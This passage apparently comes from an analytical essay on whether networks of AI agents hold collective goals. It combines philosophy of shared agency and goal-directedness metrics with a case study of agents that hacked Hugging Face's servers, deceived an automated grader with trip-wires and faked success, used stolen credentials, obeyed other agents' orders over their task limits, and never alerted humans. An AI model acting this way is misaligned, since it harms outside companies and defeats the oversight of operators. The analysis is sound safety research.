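4. Each will keep the intention if the other does, and otherwise drop it, other things being equal.
5. Each is able to find out that these conditions hold.

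Such an intention gives each traveller a reason to help the other. If one can't manage the luggage, the other should carry some of it, because the trip that each intends includes them both. Passengers who merely expect to be on the same plane have no such reason. Suppose agent A has to write a settings file and agent B has to submit a repair that uses it. If they share an intention, A should rewrite the file when B can't read it, even if nobody asks. Bratman thinks people can hold much of a shared intention implicitly, as a readiness to respond in such ways, so an investigator can look for these responses even when agents never write about acting together.

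However, this standard does not distinguish a collective goal from cooperation for individual ends. Bratman's travellers may have different reasons for going, and agents could similarly share an intention to test a settings file even if each only wants a pass for itself. An agent that carries on alone after the others have given up would fail the fourth condition, though it may care most about the group's aim.

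Bratman also offers the conditions as sufficient rather than necessary, so a group that fails them may still be acting together. The lecture leaves aside the complications of larger groups. The conditions therefore suit a team of two or three agents working on one file better than a message board with 1,200 members.

### When a group's view differs from its members' views

Bratman builds shared intention out of individual plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes whether the study of individual agency can explain all shared agency as a central question in this field. List and Pettit's work gives a reason to doubt that it can. As Jørgensen and colleagues summarise their account, a group is an agent if it has representations, motivations and a capacity to process them, even if its members share no beliefs or desires.

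In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit uses an example to show how a group's view can differ from its members' views. Three judges must decide whether to grant a retrial. The law requires one if the earlier trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess.

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
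| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not, because most judges reject each ground for a retrial, yet most support one. The court therefore has to choose a procedure. If the judges vote on the conclusion, the court grants a retrial it can't justify. If they vote on the two grounds and then apply the law, the court's view is consistent, but it refuses a retrial that two of its three members support. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma, and argues in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the same choice is implicit in the ideal of deciding public questions by reasoned debate.

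Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved, roughly, that when a group judges several connected questions, no rule that treats all members alike and all questions alike can guarantee that the group's views will be consistent whenever each member's are.

Three agents may disagree about a project that is worth continuing on either of two grounds. If one accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither, a majority vote on each ground will reject both, and the group will abandon a project that two of its members want to continue. An investigator could look for such cases by comparing what a group does with what its members conclude separately. But a short program that counts votes and applies a rule would produce the same difference, so finding one shows only that the group's view isn't a simple majority of its members'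 views, not that the group has a goal.

An investigator also can't ignore the members once the group has a consistent view. If judge A cares only about getting the retrial and the court votes on the grounds, A can falsely answer "yes" to the question about the confession. That ground then has two votes out of three, and the court orders a retrial. An investigator who treated the court as a single mind would see a well-reasoned verdict and miss A's false answer.

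*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) holds that a group's objectives supervene on those of its members, meaning that the group's objectives can't change unless something about the members' objectives changes too. But a group's goals probably also depend on how the group combines its members' goals, just as a court's verdict depends on the voting procedure as well as on the judges' views. The report also separates emergent goals from emergent capabilities, since a group may be able to do things that no member can do without having a goal of its own.

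A simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues supports this. In it, 1,000 citizens across five countries voted on how much pollution to allow. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent, and compared the prediction error with that from assuming no change. The single-agent error was 95.0% lower when payments gave citizens a reason to report their preferences truthfully, 88.6% lower when each country used the median vote, and 9.3% higher when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country.

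The citizens were the same throughout, so the way they combined their votes determined how well the single-agent description worked. The last result is harder to interpret than the others because choosing a dictator at random makes any prediction difficult. An investigator studying a network of AI agents should therefore record how the group reaches decisions. A fully automated corporation, which *From AGI to ASI* gives as an example of a possible group agent, might have written procedures. On an improvised message board, the investigator would have to infer the procedures from what happened when members disagreed.

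### Goals that improve predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that an observer may ascribe goals to a system when this helps to predict what it does, an approach called the intentional stance. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned it into a number. They measure how much better an observer predicts a system's actions by assuming a goal than by assuming random choices:

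G = average of ln P(action | goal) − average of ln P(action | random choice)

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. An observer who assumes the mouse moves at random gives each move a probability of ½, and the average logarithm of these probabilities is ln ½, or −0.69. An observer who assumes the mouse wants the cheese but sometimes errs can give the move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

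A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its moves are just as predictable. The analyst therefore has to check whether the mouse is seeking the cheese or avoiding it. No system can score above 0 for an outcome it can't affect.

A test for a group goal should check whether that goal predicts the AI agents' behavior better than their separate tasks do, as in the standard for a group agent given earlier. Comparing it with random choice is too weak a test, because almost any sensible goal would predict their behavior better than chance.

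A group may also fail at something it is trying to do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate willingness from ability by asking how far a system uses the abilities it has:

Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

The achievable result is what the system would get if it fully used its abilities. The researchers estimate this result by testing each ability separately. Suppose a group completes 50% of its projects, random actions would complete 10%, and the members' abilities would allow 90%. The group scores (50 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 0.5. A group that completed only 30% would score 1 if its members' abilities allowed no more than 30%.

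Everitt and colleagues tested eight models on tasks such as building the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using unreliable measurements of the blocks' heights. Most models did not use their abilities fully, often because they took too few measurements. All eight date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but the method is still useful. In another test, the researchers made a tower collapse partway through and checked whether the model rebuilt it. An investigator could similarly undo part of a group's work in a copy of its environment to see whether the agents redo it. Persistence alone can be misleading, though, because language models sometimes get stuck repeating an action, and counting attempts won't show whether a group is determined or stuck.

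### Changing what an action achieves

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any valve, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate the test with a mouse on ice. The mouse tries to go left or right and ends up where it intended with probability p, but otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

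pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, this is 0.675 + 0.025, or 70%, compared with 30% for going left. If the experimenter changes q to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should switch to the left. It should also switch if q stays at 0.9 and the ice becomes so slippery that p falls to 0.25, because trying to go left is then the best way to end up on the right. A mouse that had only learned to go right would fail both tests.

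Changing a system's environment to see whether it adapts can test for a goal only if the system has some way to learn of the change. Kenton and colleagues point out that an existing thermostat would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. They therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. AI agents can adapt during a run because they read about their surroundings as they work. But if an operator secretly changes how the grader works and the agents carry on as before, their behavior is not evidence about their goals.

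The same method can distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop caring how slippery the ice is. For the twenty agents with faulty tests, an investigator could set up three versions of an isolated copy of the environment. A newly discovered setting would help only the agent that finds it in the first version, only the other nineteen in the second, and nobody in the third, and the agents would know which version they were in. An agent with only individual goals should search only when it can benefit itself, provided it expects nothing in return for helping the others. An agent with a collective goal should also search when only the others can benefit. An agent that searches even when nobody can benefit may be following a habit or valuing the information for its own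 sake.

Kenton and colleagues' procedure has trouble with groups. When a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, it wrongly treats them as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues show why a shared goal isn't enough. In their example, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same reward:

| | Second agent chooses 0 | Second agent chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First agent chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

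A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1. But two agents that each respond only to the other's current choice can get stuck at 0 and 0, because switching alone reduces the reward from 1 to 0. If each instead considers how the other would respond to a switch, they reach 1 and 1, as a single agent would. An investigator could test a group by offering it a better method that works only if several members change at once. If they change together, the group is behaving more like one agent, though members that each expect to gain might also arrange the change by exchanging messages.

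Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a group can't be a non-trivial agent if none of its members responds to changes in the rest of the system. For example, a thousand fixed scripts would not form a group agent in this sense, even if together they did a great deal of damage.

### What each account predicts

These standards suggest more experiments that could distinguish between the five accounts, in addition to closing the channel and repairing the tests, which the earlier table covered. In the table below, a "private solution" is a correct answer that works only for one agent's task, and "form" is the shared way of acting in a convention.

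| Intervention | Parallel behaviour | Convention | Cooperation for individual ends | Members' collective goal | Group agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give one agent a private solution | It submits; the others carry on | It submits; the others keep the form | It submits and stops helping | It helps the others before submitting | Others cover its work if it leaves |
| Raise the cost of helping | No change | Agents keep the form until it costs more than matching is worth | Helping stops when it costs an agent more than it gains | Some members help at a loss | Work moves to members that can do it cheaply |
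| Remove the coordinator | No change | No change | Exchanges continue where agents can still arrange them | Members that know the plan carry on | Another member takes over the role |
| Replace the members | Newcomers act the same without seeing any traces | Newcomers adopt the form after seeing it | Newcomers help if they expect a return | The goal survives only if newcomers come to share it | Newcomers fill the open roles and the goal survives |
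| Change the route to the goal | Each agent looks for its own new route | The old form may linger | Agents share new routes if sharing pays | Members look for routes that help others, even if they can't use them | The group drops old jobs and assigns new ones |

These are tendencies, and several cells need a control. For instance, an investigator who replaces all the members should also start some newcomers without access to anything their predecessors left, because newcomers might adopt the same goal independently. Only a difference between the two sets of newcomers is evidence that the goal passed from one generation to the next.

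The best ways to distinguish cooperation for individual ends from a collective goal are to offer agents a private solution and to make helping use more of their own resources, because both give an agent a reason to stop helping the others. The agent must know what it would give up. If it doesn't realise that helping will use up its budget, for example, it isn't making a sacrifice. Replacing members and removing the coordinator are more useful for distinguishing a collective goal from a group agent. The last two columns can both apply, since the members of a group agent may share its goal.

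A new route should be as difficult as the old one, or the group might fail for lack of ability even if it has the goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, show how to do this with a single agent. They had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid of open squares and walls, and then reflected or rotated the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes don't affect the length of the shortest path, and the model performed about as well on the altered grids.

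Arghal and colleagues also placed a useless key in some grids. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Agents that collect logins might also be responding to something that is usually valuable, without any plan for using it. An investigator can test this by leaving decoys that plainly can't help with the supposed goal.

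### How much a sacrifice proves

Bayes' rule shows how much the strength of the evidence from a sacrifice depends on what the agent gave up. After an observation, the odds of one explanation over another equal the prior odds multiplied by the observation's probability under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose, for illustration, that an investigator initially puts the probability that the agents share a collective goal at 20% and the probability that they are cooperating for individual ends at 80%, odds of 1 to 4. Another agent then asks one member to run an experiment that puts the member itself at risk, and the member agrees.

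| Member that agrees | Probability of agreeing with a collective goal | Probability of agreeing with individual ends | Ratio | Probability of a collective goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing left to lose | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 23% |
| Has good prospects | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 71% |

A member with nothing left to lose might agree whether it has a collective goal or cares only about its own task, since refusing would gain it nothing. Its agreement therefore barely changes the odds of a collective goal, from 0.25 to 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30. A member with good prospects may well refuse even if it has a collective goal, because its own success also matters to it. But it would hardly ever agree if it cared only about its own task, so its agreement raises the odds from 0.25 to 2.5.

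Outweighing one agreement from a member with good prospects would take 13 independent agreements from members with nothing left to lose, because 1.2¹³ is about 10.7. But agreements by copies of one model are rarely independent, so 13 of them may provide little more evidence than one. A search for dramatic sacrifices will also tend to find the weaker evidence if the agents choose volunteers with little to lose. Wijk and colleagues found that recruiters in the July case often did this.

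Refusals are also evidence. Suppose ten members with good prospects receive the request and only one agrees. Each refusal has a probability of 0.7 if the group has a collective goal and 0.97 if it does not. The combined likelihood ratio is 10 × (0.7 / 0.97)⁹, or about 0.53, which lowers the probability of a collective goal from 20% to about 12%. An investigator who counted only the one volunteer would have estimated 71%. Investigators therefore need to look for everyone who received the request.

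To find out what a volunteer stood to lose, an investigator could restart several copies of it from just before the request, leave the request out, and count how many pass. The agent's own estimate of its chances also matters, because if it wrongly believed it was bound to fail, it did not think it was giving anything up.

### Whether a goal is only in the eye of the observer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine a mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it moves. An observer couldn't tell whether the mouse wants to reach the black hole or is wandering at random. And a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Observers can always describe a goal more finely, and the same behaviour will often fit several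 descriptions.

An investigator can partly answer this objection by writing down two rival goals in advance and finding a situation where they would lead to different actions. If someone replaces the cheese with bread, a mouse that is simply hungry should still come, but a mouse that wants only cheese should not. Such tests won't settle every finer distinction, so the investigator's conclusion should be no more specific than the results support. For example, evidence that a group seeks information about a grader doesn't show that it wants to help future agents.

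Rajcic and Søgaard raise a further difficulty for groups. If two mice watch each other, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious obstacle to working out what ideal agents would do, but less of one for experiments, in which the investigator runs the real agents, changes one thing and records what happens.

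Part of the objection still stands, because Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes and how finely the modeller divides them. Saying that a group has a goal therefore means only that one description of the group predicts better than the alternatives. This claim is modest, but it is enough for choosing a remedy, because an operator mainly needs to know what the agents will do after a change.

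### Role-play and learned deference

Agents that write about "the collective" may be playing a part that the conversation suggests, or deferring to others because training rewarded them for it. Deference is a particular problem for the Bayesian example, which compared only two accounts. Suppose the investigator assigns prior probabilities of 20% to deference, 20% to a collective goal and 60% to individual ends, and that a deferential agent with good prospects would agree to a request 25% of the time. After one such agreement, the probabilities are about 39% for deference, 47% for a collective goal and 14% for individual ends. The sacrifice is strong evidence against individual ends, but it barely helps to distinguish deference from a collective goal.

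Better evidence comes from requests that would not help the group. A coordinator could ask for a risky experiment whose result is already on the board. An agent that cares about the group's aim should point this out, while a deferential one may go ahead anyway. Deference is also a weaker explanation when an agent volunteers before anyone asks. To test for role-play, the investigator can replace words such as "collective" and "peers" with neutral ones, while keeping the facts and what the agent stands to lose the same. If the sacrifices stop, the wording probably prompted them.

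A habit that comes from training can still involve a goal. Kenton and colleagues note that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. Role-play is similar. If agents in a role keep adapting their methods to the same end, even when their own tasks suffer, then the role predicts their behaviour just as a goal would. How easily the role ends still matters, because a pattern that disappears when an operator changes one word calls for a different response from one that persists through every change of wording.

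### Reasons that agents write down

Since an agent's written reasoning may leave out the real cause of its action, an investigator should turn each stated reason into a prediction. If an agent writes that it is taking a risk to save the others, fresh copies of it should not take that risk when told that the others have already passed. If they still take it, the stated reason was at best incomplete. The test also works when the reasoning doesn't mention the others, since an agent may respond to their needs without writing about them.

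An investigator with access to the model's internal workings can gather evidence that depends less on what the agent writes. Arghal and colleagues trained small programs, called probes, to read information from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity while it moved through the grids. The probes recovered a rough map, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. The model's activity contained more information about the layout and about moves several steps ahead before it wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards. An investigator who probes for long-term aims only at the moment of action could therefore miss them.

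Similar probes might show whether an agent keeps track of how the others are doing. But a probe can show that this information is present without showing that the agent acts on it. Probing every member also might not reveal a goal that belongs only to the group, like that of the actor and critic pair described earlier.

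## Judging whether the OpenAI agents had a collective goal

Most of what the agents did in July fits cooperation for individual ends, because nearly all of them faced the same obstacle and any way past it would have helped each of them. It is harder to explain this way why some agents put their own tasks at risk for the others. They may have been working for a collective goal, or they may have been deferring to other agents as their training had taught them to, and the record is not enough to tell which.

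### What each agent stood to gain

Wijk and colleagues used an AI to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face between about 8:00 and 9:00 on 11 July, when more agents joined than in any other hour. An agent could receive several labels.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the agent's task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
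| Logins or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective, or returning a favour | 21 |

Only three of the 100 agents did not want information about the grader, so at least 18 of the 21 that wanted to help peers also wanted that information. The AI also chose one main reason for each agent: understanding the grader for about 60, finding solutions or transcripts for about 30, and something else for about ten. Nobody checked the labels closely, but a very large number would have to be wrong for helping others to be the usual reason.

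These figures are evidence that the agents had individual goals, but weaker evidence than they seem. A group that wanted all its members to pass would also look for information about the grader, and the label doesn't show whether an agent wanted the information for itself or for others.

Many agents also believed they would fail because they had seen the correct flag after other agents worked out how to generate it, and they expected the grader to find this in their transcripts. They called such an agent "poisoned". A poisoned agent could still gain from the group's work if any agent found a way to alter its transcript. PHASEONE[big], the successor that organised hundreds of agents, was poisoned. It assigned work on making a false success look genuine and on removing the evidence of having seen the flag. It needed both results to pass its own task, so even its work as a coordinator is consistent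 with an individual goal.

The agents had had the answers to their tests since the first night and were trying to get past a check that didn't exist. Anderson, relying on OpenAI's conference talk, instead describes the swarm's goal as getting the answers, and calls this unambitious. But Anderson is right that the group's goal stayed close to each agent's own goal. If hundreds of agents had taken up a project unrelated to their tests, their individual goals would have explained it much less well.

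### Sharing without free-riding

The agents usually shared what they found without asking for anything in return. A few made explicit trades, such as offering to keep another agent's process running in return for the same service, but these deals were a very small part of the traffic. Wijk and colleagues also noticed no free-riding, such as an agent working only on its own task while encouraging others to do the generally useful work, or persuading agents with different tasks to help with its task.

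The apparent absence of free-riding seems to favour a collective goal, because an agent that cares only about its own task should be tempted to free-ride. In a group of 1,200, one agent's work hardly changes whether the group succeeds, and every member can read the results anyway. However, most of the agents had tasks that no model had ever solved, so they gave up little by working on a common project instead. The investigators could also have missed a good deal of free-riding, because none of their twelve searches over the full set of transcripts looked for it, although one looked for agents helping their peers.

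At least one agent considered putting itself first by keeping a method off the board until it had read the data it wanted. It thought a rush of other agents might lead someone to close the gap.

The case also contains a rough version of the private-solution test, which looks at whether an agent that can pass alone leaves or stays to help. An agent called V8SAME extracted the real flag from its target program and told the board that it matched the one the others had calculated. It had no obvious need to tell them, but sending a message takes almost no effort, and the investigators do not report whether V8SAME went on helping. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra says that a number of agents with solvable tasks were on the board. Their behavior once they could pass would be better evidence than anything the stuck agents did, but Cotra gives no details about it.

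The founder's decision to pass its notes to PHASEONE[big] is weaker evidence of generosity than it first appears, because the founder could still have benefited from its successor's work. The founder was still running later that day, when it tested a technique that other agents had developed.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

The best evidence that the agents weren't pursuing purely individual goals comes from experiments they ran at risk to themselves. In one type, an agent set up a trip-wire, a small program that would send the board information about the grader after the agent submitted its answer. The agent could fail if the trip-wire was faulty, and it couldn't benefit from a working one because submitting ended its run. One agent wrote that it would never see the result and called its decision altruistic.

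In another type, an agent disabled the program it was supposed to attack to try to get the system to replace it with an easier version the agents had prepared. If this did not work, the agent could not restore the original and would almost certainly fail.

On the evening of 9 July, an agent told others to stop a different experiment because the volunteers had gone silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the previous five minutes, while no other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four. The experiment may have caused this, but the investigators did not confirm it.

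The best-documented cases show how much depends on what an agent believed it could lose.

| Agent | What it had to lose | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 53927 | A small remaining budget | Tried to force a reset of its workspace after another agent urged it to; its transcript ends soon afterwards |
| MARB | Little, since it believed it was poisoned | Decided to disable its target program |
| KAM1196A | Some remaining budget, though it believed it was poisoned | Promised to disable its target, asked for a two-hour delay, then apparently agreed under pressure |
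| EARLY[big] | A very large remaining budget, though it believed it was poisoned | Hesitated, then agreed to end its run with a trip-wire; the outcome is unknown |
| 49903 | A flag that it thought was over 90% likely to be correct | Deleted its own trip-wire minutes before submitting |

The four agents that agreed all had little budget left or little hope of passing. This is partly because PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find agents near the end of their budgets. Agreement from an agent with nothing to lose barely changes the odds of a collective goal, as the earlier example with Bayes' rule showed.

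EARLY[big] had a lot of budget left when it agreed, which makes it look like the exception. However, it reasoned that the value of its own run might already be "near zero", and a large budget is of little use to an agent that thinks it can't pass. It also worried about forfeiting its chance, so it had not entirely given up. Its agreement is therefore stronger evidence than agreement from an agent about to run out of budget, but much weaker evidence than a sacrifice by an agent that expected to succeed.

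KAM1196A's reasoning is harder to explain by individual goals. The agent weighed the result's value to many other agents against the reduced value of its own run, and concluded that going ahead was best overall. An agent that cared only about its own task would not have counted the benefit to others. But KAM1196A had also reasoned that it "should obey collective", and it mentioned fairness while a recruiter was pressing it to keep its promise, so its decision could have come from concern for the group, deference or a habit of keeping commitments. The recruiter's pressure is also evidence, because the recruiter told KAM1196A that the result would save hundreds, and an agent would hardly expect that argument to work on a peer that cared only about itself.

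Agent 49903 had invented the trip-wire, which other agents had already tried at their own risk. When its turn came, it also planned to test a new way of cheating. It estimated that the new method would matter in less than 5% of cases, while the risk of ruining its submission might be above 20%. Cotra cites this case as a sign that the agents' altruism was "not absolute", and thinks they made sacrifices when the benefit to others was large but not when it was small.

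Agent 49903 seems to have given the other agents very little weight. If 300 agents needed the result and it valued each of their passes as much as its own, a 5% chance of helping them all would be worth 15 passes, against an expected loss of 0.2 of a pass. The true benefit was smaller, since the method might have failed and another agent could have tested it, but the gap is wide. The parts of 49903's reasoning that the investigators quote do not mention other agents. This case is clearly evidence for individual goals rather than a collective one.

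The investigators did not count how many agents refused such requests, so it is unknown how common it was for agents to be willing to take risks for others.

### Orders and habits from training

Deference to other agents explains some of the behaviour better than either kind of goal. A quarter of the agents in the sample joined the attack at least partly because of an assignment or a division of labour. OpenAI had trained the persistent model to work with other agents, so it might treat a message from an unfamiliar agent as an instruction from one it was working with.

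OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because its task did not allow this. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The message contained no new reason to think the action was permitted or useful, but the first agent treated it as authorisation and continued.

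Deference does not explain all of the agents' behavior. After 49903 proposed the trip-wire on 9 July, several agents near the end of their budgets tried it before PHASEONE[big] began assigning the work, so they seem to have responded to the idea rather than to an order. Other agents bargained over requests or ignored them. During the attack, one agent complained that another was blocking a shared queue with its programs and had ignored requests to pause.

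The agents might also have been acting out a story about a swarm. Cotra says that until their third visit, the investigators did not know how much of the talk of holds and vetoes was play-acting. They then traced projects from one agent to the next and found that the messages had changed what other agents did. Even so, agents might have taken fewer risks if nobody had used words such as "sacrifice" and "collective".

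Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, suggests that OpenAI may have trained agents with a shared reward, so that each did well when the others did. The agents would then have learned to help each other out of habit, much as shared genes favour helping relatives. OpenAI says only that collaboration was beneficial in its training with several agents, and doesn't say how it divided the rewards. If Patel is right, deference is harder to distinguish from a collective goal, because training would have made the group's success part of what each agent pursued.

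Anderson argues that the agents' cooperation would be less worrying if it came mostly from their training as subagents than if it were a general strategy they learned because it helped them succeed at many kinds of tasks.

### Ethical doubts and silence towards humans

Wijk and colleagues searched between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that agents knew they were doing something unintended. The agents often wrote that they were. The investigators found no agent that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task.

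These doubts seldom changed what agents did. One agent saw another uploading malicious datasets and decided not to get involved. Another had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's servers and chose not to do either, but kept using stolen credentials. OpenAI quotes two more agents that refused to take part and says some agents took destructive action to stop transfers of private data. Such agents were a minority, since over 90% of the board's regular users joined the attack.

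The agent that continued because its peers were doing so didn't claim that the attack would help those peers. Its reasoning is more consistent with taking others' conduct as permission than with having a collective goal.

One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner, and another vetoed the email on ethical grounds, although the group wanted the dataset and a polite request might have obtained it. The veto is evidence that the group did not put its goal above everything else. The agent that objected was apparently 38148c, which soon led the way into Hugging Face's servers, so its scruples ruled out manipulating a person but not breaking into a company. The agent that had proposed the email obeyed the veto, which supports deference as an explanation.

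The agents' silence towards humans does not imply loyalty. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating, but none did. According to the AI that analysed these cases, agents thought reporting was not their task or saw no easy way to do it. Some raised the matter with the board instead. One agent that found a private key in some logs asked the other agents for urgent containment. Cotra points out that by then the agents had internet access and could simply have sent an email.

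If the agents had kept quiet out of loyalty, some should have considered reporting and decided against it to protect the others. The investigators give no reason of this kind. The agents also rarely wrote about hiding from humans, although they worked hard to deceive the automated grader. A shared blind spot in copies of one model explains this at least as well as a pact. The silence is therefore better evidence of parallel behaviour than of a collective goal, though the search relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

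### What happened when the coordinators disappeared

The group lost its main attack coordinators on 12 July, which was an unplanned test of whether it could replace its members. On 13 July an agent called CDA23 was coordinating a new effort to break into OpenAI's package store, and may also have been coordinating what remained of the attack on Hugging Face. An agent had taken over a vacant role, as one would expect if the group itself had a goal.

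The trip-wire project also resumed after a break. Work on it faded after the morning of 9 July, but PHASEONE[big] later read the early reports and assigned agents to revive it. On 11 July an agent called URI23816B, with help from at least half a dozen others, obtained part of the command that ran the grader. Later agents used this to improve their own trip-wires.

Cotra thinks OpenAI's timeline shows that agents running a different model completed another old project on 19 July, when they replaced target programs with altered ones. But OpenAI links that day's activity to another run of ExploitGym, so these agents probably had similar tasks and their own reasons to continue the work.

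The same objection applies to CDA23. An agent with an impossible task might take charge to try to pass, and the record has no comparison with newcomers that could not read the board.

The rush to attack Hugging Face is also evidence against the agents having acted as a group agent. Most of the attackers were recent arrivals, according to Cotra, and many joined without a clear idea of how the attack would help. PHASEONE[big] was organising more direct work on the grader, but agents left such projects when access to Hugging Face opened. A group that adjusted its actions to a goal should have kept more of its members on the projects most likely to achieve it. The agents' tendency to follow a visible success predicts the rush better than the aim of deceiving the grader does.

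### Rival readings of the case

OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario", and none of the causes it gives requires a collective goal. The company's shorter article, however, lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes. It quotes one agent that noticed its work had drifted from its original task to helping the swarm. An agent with a collective goal might write this, but so might one that had accepted a series of assignments.

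OpenAI supports its emphasis on unusual conditions with a later experiment. Agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems on ExploitGym when they ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. The break-ins therefore depended heavily on the setting. The experiment provides little evidence about the agents' motives towards one another, because it did not measure whether they still took risks for their peers.

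*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI treats the problem as "mostly prosaic" and that its report quotes almost none of the agents' reasoning. The shorter article quotes more than a dozen passages, but OpenAI selected them and gives little context. The objection about prosaic causes is less convincing, because ordinary causes, such as a shared obstacle and training in collaboration, could still produce agents that work for one another at their own expense. Whether the case was an outlier is a separate question from what the agents were trying to do.

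Cotra gives more weight to the agents' concern for one another. Several research projects depended on agents being willing to risk their own tasks, and Cotra regards that willingness as real but limited altruism. The records support this as a description of how the agents behaved, but less well as an explanation of why, because most of the volunteers thought they had little to lose and many were responding to requests.

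Some readers of Patel's article about the case rejected all talk of motives and civilisations, arguing that the agents are only code running on chips. Cotra replies that the agents learned human concepts from human writing and then learned to pursue goals through training. The intentional stance, which explains behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals, therefore suits them as it suits a company or an animal. Cotra also warns that the agents' drives may be very unlike human ones, and compares the difference to the one between people and ants.

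The critics have a point about particular words. "Sacrifice" suggests that an agent gives up something like a life, when it may be giving up only the last few minutes of a run it expects to fail. "Permadeath", in one agent's message, referred to the permanent loss of a target program. But replacing these words with technical ones would not answer the main question, which is whether an agent would accept a lower chance of passing so that others could pass.

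### Reruns that could decide between the accounts

Reruns would best start just before an agent such as EARLY[big] agreed to a risky experiment. Four changes to what the copies know or read would be useful. One is the request for a pointless test, described earlier, and the other three are in the table.

| Change | Individual ends | Deference | Collective goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns that it is not poisoned and will probably pass | It refuses | It often still agrees | It agrees if the others would gain enough |
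| The board only mentions that a result is missing, and nobody asks for volunteers | It does nothing | It does nothing | It sometimes volunteers |

| The agent learns that the grader accepts any correct flag | It submits at once | It waits if a coordinator tells it to | It tells the others before it submits |

The first two changes in the table matter most. If copies volunteered without being asked, despite having good prospects of their own, that would be strong evidence of a collective goal. The last change would provide weaker evidence because sending a single message takes so little effort. The investigators should therefore make the warning use up some of the agent's own budget.

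OpenAI could test the role of training by comparing the persistent model with a version that never practised working with other agents. If fewer agents volunteered in that version, the result would support the company's explanation. Another rerun could give agents an obvious way to report problems to a human. If they used it, they probably stayed silent earlier out of habit or because they had no way to report. If they discussed reporting and refused in order to protect the others, loyalty would become a serious explanation.

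Cotra would also like the case repeated with different kinds of impossible tasks. The hacking theme may have made the agents more willing to break rules, but Cotra thinks the impossibility mattered more, because an agent with an impossible biology task also escaped its restrictions. The comparison would help explain the break-ins, but it would not show whom the agents were trying to help.

Researchers could run a first round of tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, though the results might not carry over to the persistent model. Cotra thinks OpenAI made a mistake by cutting off access to that model, and argues that researchers should be able to study it under much tighter security.

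## Security risks that need no collective goal

A network of AI agents can cause serious harm even if every agent pursues only its own task. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025, describes three kinds of failure: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when people wanted them to compete or work separately.

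The 2025 report also lists seven factors that make these failures more likely. Nearly all of them have since appeared in incidents or experiments.

| Risk factor | How it can cause harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents lack facts that others have, or deceive one another | Agents with conflicting orders mistook one another for saboteurs |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or connection affects the whole group | Cheating spread between neighbouring agents in Vaid's experiments |
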